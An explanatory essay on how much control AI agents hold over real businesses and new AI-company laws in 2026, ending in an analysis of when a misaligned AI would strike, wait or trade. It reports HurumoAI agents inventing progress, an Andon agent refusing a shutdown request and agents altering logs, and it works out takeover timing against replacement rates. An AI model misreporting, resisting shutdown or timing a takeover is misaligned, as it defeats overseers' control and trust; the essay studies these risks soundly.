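In August the shop made headlines when its AI manager, Luna, fired an employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it for months, until Andon's staff prompted it to look for existing policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended firing the worker, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026),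 in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the humans had more or less led Luna to the decision. On the four-way measure, the firing was work done by AI and a decision made with human review.

The shop's clerk described an even smaller role for Luna. In an IEEE Spectrum interview that Slashdot quotes, he said "It's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because following them would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna keeps asking him to pick up an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still called Luna a decent manager.

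In Stockholm, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for baristas. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink. Less than $5,000 of its budget of over $21,000 remained, though much of the money had been spent on setup.

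According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), both businesses were still losing money in September, and high rent and wages made a profit hard to reach. Andon Labs thought each new model had brought a clear improvement and expected profits eventually. That month it opened Pion, the software it uses to run these businesses, to outsiders on a waiting list. Andon Labs is doing all this to learn when AI could gather resources in the real world by itself, which is close to the subject of premise 2. It worries that a misaligned AI might spend its earnings on some other aim.

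### HurumoAI and Skyfall

Businesses that exist only online don't need anyone to operate physical equipment such as a coffee machine. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded one, HurumoAI, with AI agents in nearly every post, including co-chief executive. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that within three months the agents built a working prototype of an app that browses the web for people who want to procrastinate, then emails them a summary. The company had made no money by May 2026.

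Ratliff estimated that about a tenth of what the agents told him was invented. The agent serving as chief technology officer reported a 40 percent improvement in the app's performance on phones, though no development work had been done. Once an agent had made something up, it stayed in the agent's memory as fact. Agents also rarely kept working unless Ratliff prompted them, but when he joked about a company outing, they sent more than 150 messages about venues and dates. HurumoAI was nominally an almost entirely AI-run firm, but Ratliff, its one human executive, spent much of his time finding out which work was real.

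Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, chose to buy companies that already had customers. In July, PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described Skyfall's plan to spend up to $1 million on a small online business, let its AI control pricing, marketing, support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue in six months. Humans would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents and filing taxes.

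By November Skyfall AI had bought three businesses and was running them with a network of agents called Steve. One had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent, another's was still 3 percent below its level at purchase, and Skyfall had owned the third too briefly to judge (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). This is the best commercial result of any of these experiments, but with only two businesses and a few months of data, it is hard to tell how much of the change Steve caused.

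People also kept more authority than the July plan suggested. Skyfall AI explains in its launch announcement that software checks every proposed action against the owner's rules, then either runs it, runs it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 by itself but hold anything larger. Steve can rewrite parts of its own code and add rules it has learned, but only within the limits the owner has set. An assessor could tell more or less directly from the owner's rules which decisions Steve makes without review, which is much harder in a company where the boundary is an unwritten habit.

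### Established companies and public bodies

Outside the experiments, published facts usually cover spending on AI or the work it does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* names the trading firms Jump Trading and Balyasny as users of Claude. A trading firm could use Claude to summarise company reports, write software or place orders, but only placing orders would give it control of money. In factories, Google DeepMind's robot software sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96 percent. This is real physical labour, but at that rate about 40 of every 1,000 parts would still need a person's attention. Counts of robots can also overstate AI's role, since many industrial robots repeat a fixed motion without any AI.

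AI's work is easiest to see in software. According to the same PYMNTS report, an OpenAI security model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI lets only approved customers use that model, and its ability to find flaws does not mean it has permission to change the browser on millions of computers. An assessor should ask who approves each change and whether that person reads it.

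The AIs' ability to make payments varies even among the experiments. Anthropic's shopkeeper couldn't pay for anything in the second phase of its experiment, Luna had a card and access to the shop's bank account, and Steve's spending depends on its owner's rules.

None of the experiments involved a power grid, a government office or a weapon, so their results can't be applied to those, but the same questions are relevant. A grid operator's AI is doing work when it forecasts demand, but it is making decisions if it opens and closes switches overnight with no engineer on duty. A benefits office might use AI to draft letters or to refuse claims. For an army, what matters is whether AI can choose a target or fire without a person's approval, which can't be determined from the price or number of its drones.

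The largest sums in the AI industry go into data centres, but humans control this capital, even when the finished site does nothing except run AI. A technology company's directors approve the budget for a new site, human lenders and shareholders supply the money, and the company decides which models run there. The models cannot sell the building or redirect the lease. The spending still matters for premise 2, because each new data centre adds to what people could later hand over to AI. Until they do, the assessor should record the data centre as potential AI control.

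### Two trading firms

An example in Sabien's essay for MIRI helps explain why people hand more control to AI. An investment firm that studies its AI's advice before acting falls behind a rival that makes the recommended trades right away.

Some invented numbers illustrate the pressure. Suppose the cautious firm's staff can check 500 trades a day, while its rival makes 5,000. Each trade earns $100 before any losses from errors. Errors cost the rival an average of $20 per trade, while the cautious firm catches all of its own. The rival then earns $400,000 a day and the cautious firm earns $50,000, before paying its checkers. The two firms would earn the same only if errors cost the rival $90 per trade.

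The example depends on the AI reliably beating human traders, a condition Sabien states, and on a second condition, that checking is what limits the number of trades. Andon Market places only a handful of orders a day, so its owners would gain very little by giving up their power to review a firing. Unreviewed decisions would probably build up first where they are small, quick and numerous, as with Orrell's quotes, and much later where they are rare and large, as with its solar field.

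Sabien's example leaves out a middle option, in which firms let small trades through and hold the big ones, much as Skyfall's rules do with refunds. That protects a firm from one terrible trade, but it wouldn't stop 5,000 small trades that are all wrong in the same direction.

Competition between companies adds to the pressure. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the danger to established companies would come from AI-first rivals with basically no humans in them. He guessed that AI could replace the people at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five. Andon Labs has built its plans on this expectation and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, believes human oversight will become impractical because it reduces efficiency too much. Sabien adds that AI can convert a company's data and rebuild its software connections itself, which makes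 old software cheaper to replace and lets the company move to a stronger model soon after one appears.

### What slows the handover

AI's unreliability is the most obvious limit on how much of the economy it runs. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a November 2026 test in which the news site VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a real software project of about 8,400 lines. Each model had three attempts at fixing each fault. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 10 of the 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine. Every model fixed the simplest fault each time, and none fixed the hardest, in which two errors hid each other. A manager who can't tell in advance which kind of fault she has will want to check all the repairs. This limit weakens as models improve, and it has already mostly disappeared for running vending machines.

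Liability should last longer, because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An economist in Stockholm asked AP who would be to blame if a customer at Andon's café got food poisoning. For now, a human organisation is responsible in these businesses. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, and it has said that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. A company that has to pay for an AI's mistakes has a reason to keep someone in a position to prevent them. How the law treats companies without people is a separate question.

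Regulation has been a weaker obstacle than one might expect. Mona obtained its permits, and the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, although Mona often messaged baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Sweden. Rules that require a named human are harder to get past, as Skyfall found with banking and taxes. Private companies' rules can also be an obstacle. LinkedIn banned all of HurumoAI's agents under its policy against bots, though Kyle had already collected more than 300 connections.

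Some of the café's customers enjoyed the novelty of picking up a telephone to talk to Mona. Slashdot describes an SFGate reporter's visit to Andon Market, where he found the shop empty and had to buy a soda by telephone from Luna, which mistook the soda for a lollipop, while a human clerk stood at the counter. Customers can shop elsewhere when the AI makes their lives harder, but they don't have that choice when it works out of sight, as it would in Orrell's pricing.

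### The checklist in late 2026

An assessor could now fill in the six-item takeover checklist for the businesses that AI has run so far. "Partly supplied" means AI can use the item, but people set the limit or could quickly take it back.

| Item | State | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and energy | Partly supplied | AI runs on computers that people pay for and could switch off |
| Money | Partly supplied | Budgets of up to $100,000, all owned by humans; the shop and café lose money |
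| Physical labour | Partly supplied | A few clerks and baristas follow AI instructions, not always; robots sort parts |
| Authority to act | Partly supplied | AI orders stock and arranges contracts; people review firings and large decisions |
| Human dependence | Absent | The owners could close any of these businesses at a modest loss |
| Means to resist being switched off | Absent | The owners hold the leases, the bank accounts and the software |

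No item is fully supplied, so premise 2 is false of these businesses today. The economy as a whole is harder to mark, but human dependence is probably partly supplied there already. Sabien wrote in March 2025 that some institutions would not notice at once if all AI went offline, but that there were fewer of them than two years before. He added that nobody has built anything like a general off switch for advanced AI, and that it isn't clear what would happen if a president ordered every AI company to shut down. This human disorganisation would give an AI some protection even if it had no ability to resist. The assessor should leave the entries for power grids, governments and armed forces open until she knows which decisions AI makes there without review.

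An incident during the Fortune test is relevant to the last row. A journalist asked Andon's agent to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. An agent running a shop would be useless if any customer could shut it down, so the refusal may only mean that the agent recognized that the journalist had no authority over it. Andon's staff could still have turned it off.

The entries could also change at very different speeds. Robots that can replace clerks and baristas may take years to build, and dependence grows gradually as companies forget how they used to work. But a company can give an AI more authority or money in an afternoon. A Skyfall owner who tires of approving refunds can raise the limit from $30 to $3,000 by editing one rule, and Orrell's board could do the same for fuel.

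## Who owns an AI-run company and who answers for it

In the experiments so far, people owned the money that the AI spent and could close the business at any time. In 2026, officials in Argentina and the US state of Delaware proposed laws allowing companies in which humans would have a smaller role. Under such laws, an AI could manage a company that itself owned property, and some of the AI's control might then rest on legal rights instead of permission that someone could withdraw.

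### Permission and rights

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Orrell Freight owns its trucks, and Orrell's shareholders own only their shares. Most companies have limited liability, so shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. If Orrell had $1.5 million and owed an injured driver $2 million, $500,000 of the debt would go unpaid. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* points out that company law assumes there are people behind every decision and places duties of care and loyalty on them.

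Orrell's AI manager is not a legal person. According to The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, a contract signed by an agent binds a Delaware company only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the company's own documents, such as a board resolution. Apparent authority arises when the company's conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe the agent is allowed to sign. Orrell's board can withdraw the manager's authority, but the contracts it has already signed stay in force. If nobody tells the fuel supplier, the manager's next order might also bind Orrell.

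The bank's analyst could find out what kind of control an AI has by asking whose name each asset is in, who can dismiss the AI without its cooperation, and who would hold the assets afterwards. At Orrell, the company owns the assets, the board can dismiss the manager, and the trucks would still be Orrell's the next day, so the manager only has permission to use them.

If an AI ran a company with no owners and no human directors, it still wouldn't own the company's trucks. But only a court or a regulator could remove it, so the company's rights would be almost as useful to the AI as rights of its own. Even where humans can dismiss an AI, doing so may be costly, as it would be in Orrell's robot warehouses.

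### Argentina's automated company

At the end of May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Senate a bill to rewrite the country's company law. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operation. The company would use its own assets to pay for any damage its AI caused. In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, an official gives the example of an algorithm that writes news articles. A newspaper could hire it as a company, and anyone it harmed could claim against that company's assets.

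Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, described a more radical idea in the Financial Times on 3 June. According to Daily Maverick, they promised a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own as well as operate, with human shareholders allowed but not required. Article 14's definition covers who does the work, not who owns the company, so a company with ordinary human shareholders could meet it.

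Sturzenegger's original text of the bill did not require automated companies to have human administrators. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that it even allowed AI agents to sit on boards in place of humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Automated companies are easy to confuse with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), a separate type of company the bill also creates. DAOs operate by rules written into shared software, and Article 260 requires them to have human administrators.

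In August, the government backed away from allowing automated companies with no human involvement. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that each automated company would need someone responsible for it. She suggested that its governing body should include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so an assessor who found a company in that post would have to trace the ownership and appointments until she reached a human who could stop the AI.

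The bill has apparently not passed. It was still in committee in late September, and Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II* (2026) does not list it among the measures from the Senate's late November session. A rival bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would combine automated companies with rules on human responsibility and the identification of their real owners. As El Cronista explains, existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without people, since a company's members must be humans or legal persons that humans represent.

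The bill draws on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic. Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* reports that Kargieman proposed supervisory bodies, insurance, an off switch and a human committee that would share liability for the company's debts. The AI specialist Maximiliano Firtman objected that the bill doesn't specify any of these. The lawyer Pablo Serdán argued that even with a named human, it could be difficult to hold a company's owners liable. Courts can go after their personal wealth when harm is intentional, but it is hard to prove that a person intended a decision that an algorithm made. The Buenos Aires researchers added that people who are too far removed from the consequences have less reason to pay for supervision.

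### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal is narrower but could have more influence. In 2022, 68 percent of Fortune 500 companies had their legal home in the state, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by the law firm Fasken. Delaware News reported that the state's legislators had asked its AI Commission to draft a law for testing AI agents in corporate governance. The resulting draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would create a type of company called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

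Each AIC would have a single owner, its "member", and an AI agent as its manager. The member could in principle be a human or a Delaware company. But the draft at first allows AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial), which only organisations can apply to join, so every AIC in the trial would belong to another legal entity. One AIC could not be the member of another. The draft does not expressly bar an AIC from owning an ordinary company that is the member of a second AIC, although the committee that admits applicants could refuse.

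The member could replace the AI, read any of the company's records or dissolve the company, and applicants would have to swear that they were technically able to terminate the AI. If the AI stopped working or the member removed it, the member would have to run the business and find a new AI within 30 days. The AIC would own its property, but if it was dissolved, whatever remained after its debts would go to the member. The answers to the analyst's questions are much the same for an AIC's manager as for Orrell's. The manager has permission, which a human or a human-run company can withdraw.

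The capital rules are meant to keep enough money in the company to pay for its mistakes. An AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount set by Delaware's Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash. Suppose the minimum were $250,000 and an AIC owed its suppliers $600,000. It would need more than $850,000 in assets, including $250,000 in cash. If it had $900,000 in assets and then lost a lawsuit for $3 million, it would owe $3.6 million, and its assets would cover a quarter of that.

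The member would generally be protected from such claims if the AIC had enough capital when it acted. The member would lose that protection if it used the AIC for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or if it let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Another clause requires the member to add capital when necessary and lets creditors enforce this. It is unclear how the two rules would apply together after a very large loss.

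Each AIC would also have to file a reasonably detailed statement of purpose and stay within it. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking. Fasken also describes limits encoded in the AI itself, which the AI would have to check before each action. The June draft doesn't spell out such a check, though the committee could add one by rule.

The manager would have to keep a signed record of every action. Officials could demand these records, but the public could not, because records submitted to the sandbox would be confidential. Customers would learn before any transaction that they were dealing with a temporary experiment that the state did not endorse.

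The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for at most 24 months. Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill needs a three-fifths majority in both houses because it imposes a tax. The state has a financial interest in the outcome. Company fees and taxes supply about a third of its revenue, and Fasken reports that the Secretary of State cited income from AICs as part of the reason for the proposal. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Secretary set out the plan with John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai.

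### Older routes, and bans

Lawyers had already found ways to put software in charge of a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described one in which a person founds a limited liability company, adopts an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. Whether the company survives without members depends on state law. Delaware's draft would prevent this for AICs by requiring an AIC with no member to dissolve. In a co-written 2023 paper in Science, Nay argued that existing law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI from running a company. The Argentine official who spoke to elDiarioAR also pointed to existing models in Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands.

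Idaho and Utah have moved in the opposite direction, passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws keep an AI from owning a trucking company, but they don't obviously keep the company's human owners from letting an AI run it. Delaware itself has barred AI agents from holding nursing or physician licences since April 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the law. That rule depends on the work being done, so it applies whether the AI's employer is an AIC or an ordinary hospital.

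### The dispute over legal status

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the same newspaper. He argued that legal personhood would give an AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems, with no human to hold accountable when things went wrong. A machine does not fear prison as a human executive does. Harari warned that a country could become an "AI-state" in which non-human corporations ruled the people. Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as the origin of limited liability, and Harari recalled that the same company had governed the people of Batavia, now Jakarta, for its own profit.

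Milei replied that legal status would make AI easier to govern. Authorities could monitor a registered entity, fine it, disable it, seize its assets or dissolve it. Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay argued similarly in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct visible and traceable and gives injured people a defined entity to bring claims against. The Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley, who dislikes Milei's zeal for deregulation, uneasily agreed with him on this point. If an unnamed agent empties someone's account, he wrote, there is nobody to summon or shut down. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, sided with Harari and thought agents should have no more rights than a laptop.

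Milei and Harari are partly answering different questions. Milei is right that a court can act more easily against a company with a name, an address and a bank account. But every penalty on the list depends on someone noticing the offence, and Milei combined the plan with a pledge to keep AI unregulated, which could leave no regulator to notice it.

Harari questions whether anyone would have a reason to prevent the offence. Critics whom Fasken reviews make the same point, noting that human managers are restrained by their reputations, jobs and consciences as well as by fear of prison. Delaware keeps some of this pressure because the member could lose its investment. Argentina's original bill kept less because it did not require any human managers.

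Dissolution is also a weaker remedy when people depend on a company as much as Sabien's hospital depends on its AI. A judge might hesitate to order it, and Delaware's draft would let a dissolved AIC keep trading for a reasonable time while it wound up its affairs. Officials can use the company's registration to find out where to send the order, but registration does little to reduce the harm to people who depend on the company.

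A different argument for AI rights is based on incentives. An AI that could own property and enforce contracts would have something to lose in a conflict with humans, so it might prefer to trade. This incentive would work only on an AI that valued what it stood to lose and doubted it could win. Neither proposal is a good test of the idea, because the company, not the AI, would own the property, and in Delaware the member could dissolve the company at will.

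### Many companies, one model

Both sides of that dispute tend to picture one AI and one company. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers what happens when there are thousands, in a paper whose argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Creating another AI company costs almost nothing, so an owner can split a business into many small ones with little money in each.

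Suppose a company with $5 million runs 100 warehouses, and a fire at one of them does $2 million of damage to the neighbours. The company can pay in full. If the owner had put each warehouse into its own company with $50,000, the total capital would be the same but the neighbours would get only $50,000. A rule that every company must hold at least $50,000 would not help them. Zucca proposes adding up liability across all the companies one owner controls.

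That remedy fails if the fires have a common cause. Many AI companies will run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm at all of them at once. If all 100 warehouses burned, the damage would be $200 million, and the owner's $5 million would cover little of it. Only the model's developer could have prevented the defect, yet under current rules developers bear a small fraction of such losses. Zucca argues that a developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model couldn't pay, or the full harm if nobody could observe its safety work. For comparison, a firm that packages loans and sells them to investors must keep at least 5 percent of the risk.

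Insurance-style capital rules have a similar gap. Under a 99.5 percent standard, a company must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It can meet that standard without holding any capital for a shared failure expected once in 500 years, and it gains almost nothing by preventing one.

Zucca is writing about accidents, but the same structure matters for takeover. A hundred companies with different names and owners would look like separate actors, but if one misaligned model ran them all, their managers might share an aim. Karnofsky counts all AIs as a single side, which would be a better approximation in that case than in an economy with many unrelated models. An assessor would therefore want to know which model runs each company, as well as who owns it.

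### Orrell on the register

Orrell could become a test of both positions. It is now a human-owned company with an AI manager, so neither the Delaware draft nor the Argentine bill would require it to change its legal form. Suppose the board moved pricing and fuel purchasing into a new subsidiary, Orrell Dispatch AIC, with Orrell as its member. Delaware's draft specifies what the founding certificate may contain, and the table shows what the bank's analyst could learn from public filings in each case.

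| What the analyst wants to know | Orrell today | With Orrell Dispatch AIC | Where else she could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI makes decisions | Not shown | Shown | Board minutes |
| Which decisions | Not shown | Shown in outline, as the company's purpose | Board resolutions, software permissions |
| Which model | Not shown | Not shown | Operating agreement, supplier contracts |
| How much money the AI can spend | Not shown | Not shown | Instructions to the bank |
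| Who can dismiss it | Not shown | The member's name | The company's own rules |

The subsidiary would save her some work, because she would know at once that an AI handled pricing and fuel, and she would have a standard to hold it to. If Orrell Dispatch ordered backup generators, it would be acting outside its stated purpose, and the state could ask a court to dissolve it. But a broader purpose, such as "logistics and supporting infrastructure", could cover the generators too. Argentina's reform would allow companies to state a generic purpose, which would remove even this check.

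A more serious gap is that an AIC need not publicly disclose which model runs it. Its operating agreement must summarise the AI's structure, abilities and training, but the company need not file that agreement, and the founding certificate may contain only the items the draft lists. A member of the public could find every AIC in Delaware and still be unable to tell whether one model ran them all.

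The activity records would contain far more detail. The analyst has no right to see them, but Orrell does, as the member, and the bank could make its loan conditional on Orrell sharing them. The analyst would then have every quote and fuel order, but the manager would have written them. A signature can show who made a record, but not that the record is complete. Fasken notes that recent incidents in which AI agents altered records and logs have raised doubts about using an agent's own log to check its conduct. The analyst could compare the log with bank statements, suppliers' invoices and the depots' fuel meters, as an auditor would with a human bookkeeper.

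Even an accurate log would list the manager's purchases but not its reasons. Delaware's draft would presume that an AI intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. That presumption helps a court decide who should pay, but it would not help the analyst learn why the manager bought a battery.

If Orrell stayed as it is, the register would show almost nothing of what its AI manager does. The manager would still send quotes and order fuel without review, and Orrell's public filings would look the same as they did when people did the work. This limits Milei's argument, because registration exposes only the companies that register, and Orrell's owners already have limited liability without it. It also limits Harari's argument, because a misaligned manager would not need legal personhood to get into the financial system if a human-owned company had already given it access.

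## What economic growth can reveal about an AI's intentions

Bank statements and fuel meters can show the bank's analyst what Orrell's manager bought, but she also wants to know why. A misaligned manager might reveal its intentions by moving against its owners too soon or by building up the company in a way that a loyal manager would not. Under premise 3, however, such a manager would do better to wait, and under premise 4, its visible steps in the meantime would match those of an ordinary business. Neither premise holds in every case, and simple arithmetic helps show where they fail.

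### When an AI has reason to seek power

Power is useful for almost any goal, but Carlsmith thinks it is too quick to infer from this, as writers on AI risk often do, that AIs will seek it. He admits that he left the inference too vague in some of his earlier work, and describes three sets of conditions that an AI has to meet before it seeks power in the way people worry about.

The agency conditions require that the AI can make plans, that its plans drive its behaviour, and that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider plans for seizing power. A chatbot that writes a plan when a user asks for one does not meet these conditions if nothing it does later depends on the plan.

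The motivation conditions are that the AI cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power, but it wouldn't have time to get it by hacking. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or come close, because such AIs are useful. A company that wants help growing over the next five years needs an AI that can plan that far ahead.

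Some misaligned AIs might not meet them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes systems that care only about the reward for their current task. Copies of such a system generally don't share a goal, and many could be satisfied with modest resources. At Orrell, a manager like this might fake a fuel report to make this week's figures look better, but it would have no reason to spend three years preparing for anything. Redwood still expects wildly superhuman versions to pose an enormous risk.

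The incentive conditions are the hardest to judge. Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The AI's choice depends on how likely the plan is to succeed, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how content it already is. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with $10 million. She would have to lie, steal and spend the rest of her life on the run, so if she likes her job, she may well decide not to try.

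Carlsmith says that the traditional argument for expecting takeover avoids most of these complications by imagining an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would hardly worry about failure and could choose a method it didn't object to, so even a slight preference for power would be enough to motivate a takeover. An AI whose owners can still switch it off is in a much weaker position and has to weigh the risks.

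### Striking now or waiting

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a misaligned AI runs many firms like Orrell and cares only about gaining power. If it tries to take over now, its chance of success is 0.01. If it waits three years while people hand it more of the economy, that chance rises to 0.5. But its developers or customers may replace or retrain it before then, at a rate of 0.7 a year. It therefore has roughly an even chance of lasting each year, and a chance of e^(-2.1), or about 0.12, of lasting all three. Waiting gives it an overall chance of success of 0.5 × 0.12, or about 0.06, which is about six times its chance if it acts now.

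The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Chance if it strikes now | Chance if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.061 | Wait |
| Replacement rate of 1.5 a year | 0.01 | 0.006 | Strike |
| Success after waiting only 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.006 | Strike |
| Six years of waiting needed | 0.01 | 0.007 | Strike |
| Success now already 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.061 | Strike |

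With the other numbers unchanged, waiting stops being worthwhile when the replacement rate exceeds 1.3 a year, or an average life of less than about nine months. That rate is plausible. Sabien expects companies to move to a stronger model soon after one appears, and a company that did so twice a year would have a replacement rate of about 2. The AI's chance of success from waiting would then be only about 0.001.

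Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, concludes instead that an AI gains nothing by delaying a takeover. In one of his examples, an AI receives one unit of reward at each step, has a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step, and values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous step's. Cooperating forever is worth about 50 units to it. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus whatever it loses in the fight, so it should fight immediately if that loss is below about 49 units and otherwise never. Waiting doesn't help because Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds, so delay can only add to the risk of shutdown. This assumption is reasonable for an AI that is already overwhelmingly strong, but a weaker AI's main reason to wait would be to improve its chance of success.

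*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that wants to tamper with its own reward but fears that humans would shut it down for doing so. If humans could still defeat it, it would have to hold back until it had a workable plan for takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that an AI might stop waiting once it had enough economic or political influence, controlled critical infrastructure, or judged that people had become dependent on it. Orrell's growth partly meets each of these conditions.

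Training may also remove the impatient AIs. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) pointed out that developers who catch an AI misbehaving will train it not to do that again. He thought it unclear whether the AI would learn to behave well or only to avoid misbehaviour that humans would catch. If some AIs learn only to avoid getting caught, the misaligned ones still in service after several rounds of this training will mostly be patient. So premise 3 could be true of the misaligned AIs that an analyst is likely to meet, even if many others would strike early.

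### Successors and rivals

The calculation assumes that an AI can no longer achieve its aim once it is replaced. But if the next model would pursue the same aim, it hardly matters which model is running when the opportunity comes. At the company that replaces its AI twice a year, waiting would still be better for the AI than striking now if there were more than about a 2 percent chance that the model in place three years later shared its aim.

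Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines this possibility for AIs that arrive too early to have much chance of gaining power themselves. Models trained in similar ways might end up with similar aims. But that wouldn't help an AI that wanted something for itself, since a successor with the same aim would want it for its own benefit. And if many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, two misaligned models may well end up with different ones. Developers could make such differences more likely by changing the training data between models.

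An early AI might also hope that a later one would reward it for its help, but the two could not agree on terms beforehand. It might instead try to shape its successor's aims, but Redwood doubts this would work, because the developers had already failed to give the early AI the aims they wanted, and the AI would have to work in secret with less feedback. Redwood thinks many early AIs would do better to reveal their misalignment and help make later models safe in exchange for something from humans, such as money held in trust for the AI's purposes. The calculation above leaves out such offers, and a good enough one could be better for the AI than either striking or waiting.

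Other AIs complicate the choice further. Christiano imagined a world in which AIs already run warehouses, factories and most investment firms, and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. The rest would stop an AI that rebelled alone, so an AI has reason to rebel only if it expects the others to join in. He compared this to a human revolt or coup. All the AIs might behave well for years, until some shock made human control look weak and a few AIs defected, persuading the others to follow. He called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put the probability of such outcomes in the tens of percent.

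A rival might also seize power first, which has the same effect on a waiting AI as a higher replacement rate. If rivals added 0.3 a year to the original rate of 0.7, the chance of success from waiting would fall from 0.06 to about 0.025. That is still better than the 0.01 chance from striking early, and the need for allies would presumably lower the chance of an early strike alone even further. Carlsmith adds that when the first superintelligent AI appears, somewhat weaker AIs will probably already be helping humans with security and oversight. He doesn't find this very reassuring, since those AIs could team up against humans or separately stop following instructions.

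### Trade instead of takeover

An AI might also never attempt a takeover. If it is much better than people at making money, it could become extremely rich legally, and the richer it became, the less it would gain by taking what humans still owned. Defenders of this view add that an AI would have its own reasons to uphold property rights, since newer and stronger AIs might be able to rob it.

The appeal of the lawful option depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the last, so that they would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. Suppose the waiting AI could trade its 6 percent chance of getting everything for a guaranteed share of the world's resources. It would want more than 6 percent if it valued resources in proportion to their amount, but would accept less than half a percent if its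 satisfaction rose only with the square root of its resources.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an acquisitive AI with no concern for humans might not take everything. If humans can credibly punish theft, the AI will buy what it wants. If it is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival AI's territory, it will take less so that they stay. If they can't flee, it will tax them rather than plunder them, as a sensible dictator would. Suppose plunder yields 100 units in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, because people stop producing, while taxation yields 40 every year. In Thompson's model, the AI will choose taxation if it values next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's. He expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient.

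Only the case with credible punishment is lawful trade. An AI that taxes people who can neither resist nor leave has already taken over, and Thompson's optimism is about how it would treat them after the takeover. The AI's patience also depends on whether it expects to survive. If it had only a 50% chance of lasting another year, it would value next year's income at about half of this year's and would choose plunder.

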